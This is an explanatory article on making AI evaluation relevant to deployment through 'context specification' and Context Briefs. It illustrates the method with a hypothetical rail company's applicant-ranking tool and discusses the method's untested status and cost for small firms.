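Giving a metric a role won't help if it measures the wrong thing. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (March 2026) proposed in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that organisations define the context of use before they choose tests. They call this context specification. A team asks the people who will use, manage or be affected by a product what matters to them, turns their concerns into things it can observe, and records the results in a short document called a Context Brief.

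In one hypothetical example, a rail company wants AI software to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. Managers ask whether the tool will save time or create extra work, and whether staff will rely on it too much. The team reasons that over-reliance could happen because recruiters are short of time and may accept the top-ranked applicants without reading the other applications, even though the ranking may give too little weight to skill in handling disruption.

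The team can then see that it needs to find out how often recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the application before or after the software's summary. A benchmark couldn't measure either, because both depend on what recruiters do. The company would have to watch people use the tool, perhaps in a pilot, before deciding whether to adopt it.

Context specification is also untested, because Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. The brief lists the decisions ahead, such as whether to continue after a pilot, but it doesn't set final metrics or a rule for making those decisions. The rail company could learn that recruiters accept the top-ranked applicant 95% of the time and still not know whether that is too often.

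A bigger obstacle could be that the process requires good internal records, time from many people, and staff who understand both measurement and the workplace. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that the effort of learning a new evaluation platform often outweighs its benefits, and most of the start-ups in the AlphaEval survey leave testing to developers who also have other work. These companies may benefit more from writing one sentence before the test that states which score would lead them to stop the launch and who would stop it. Researchers could test this by asking half of a few dozen teams to write the sentence, then counting how many teams in each group delayed or changed a product after a bad result.
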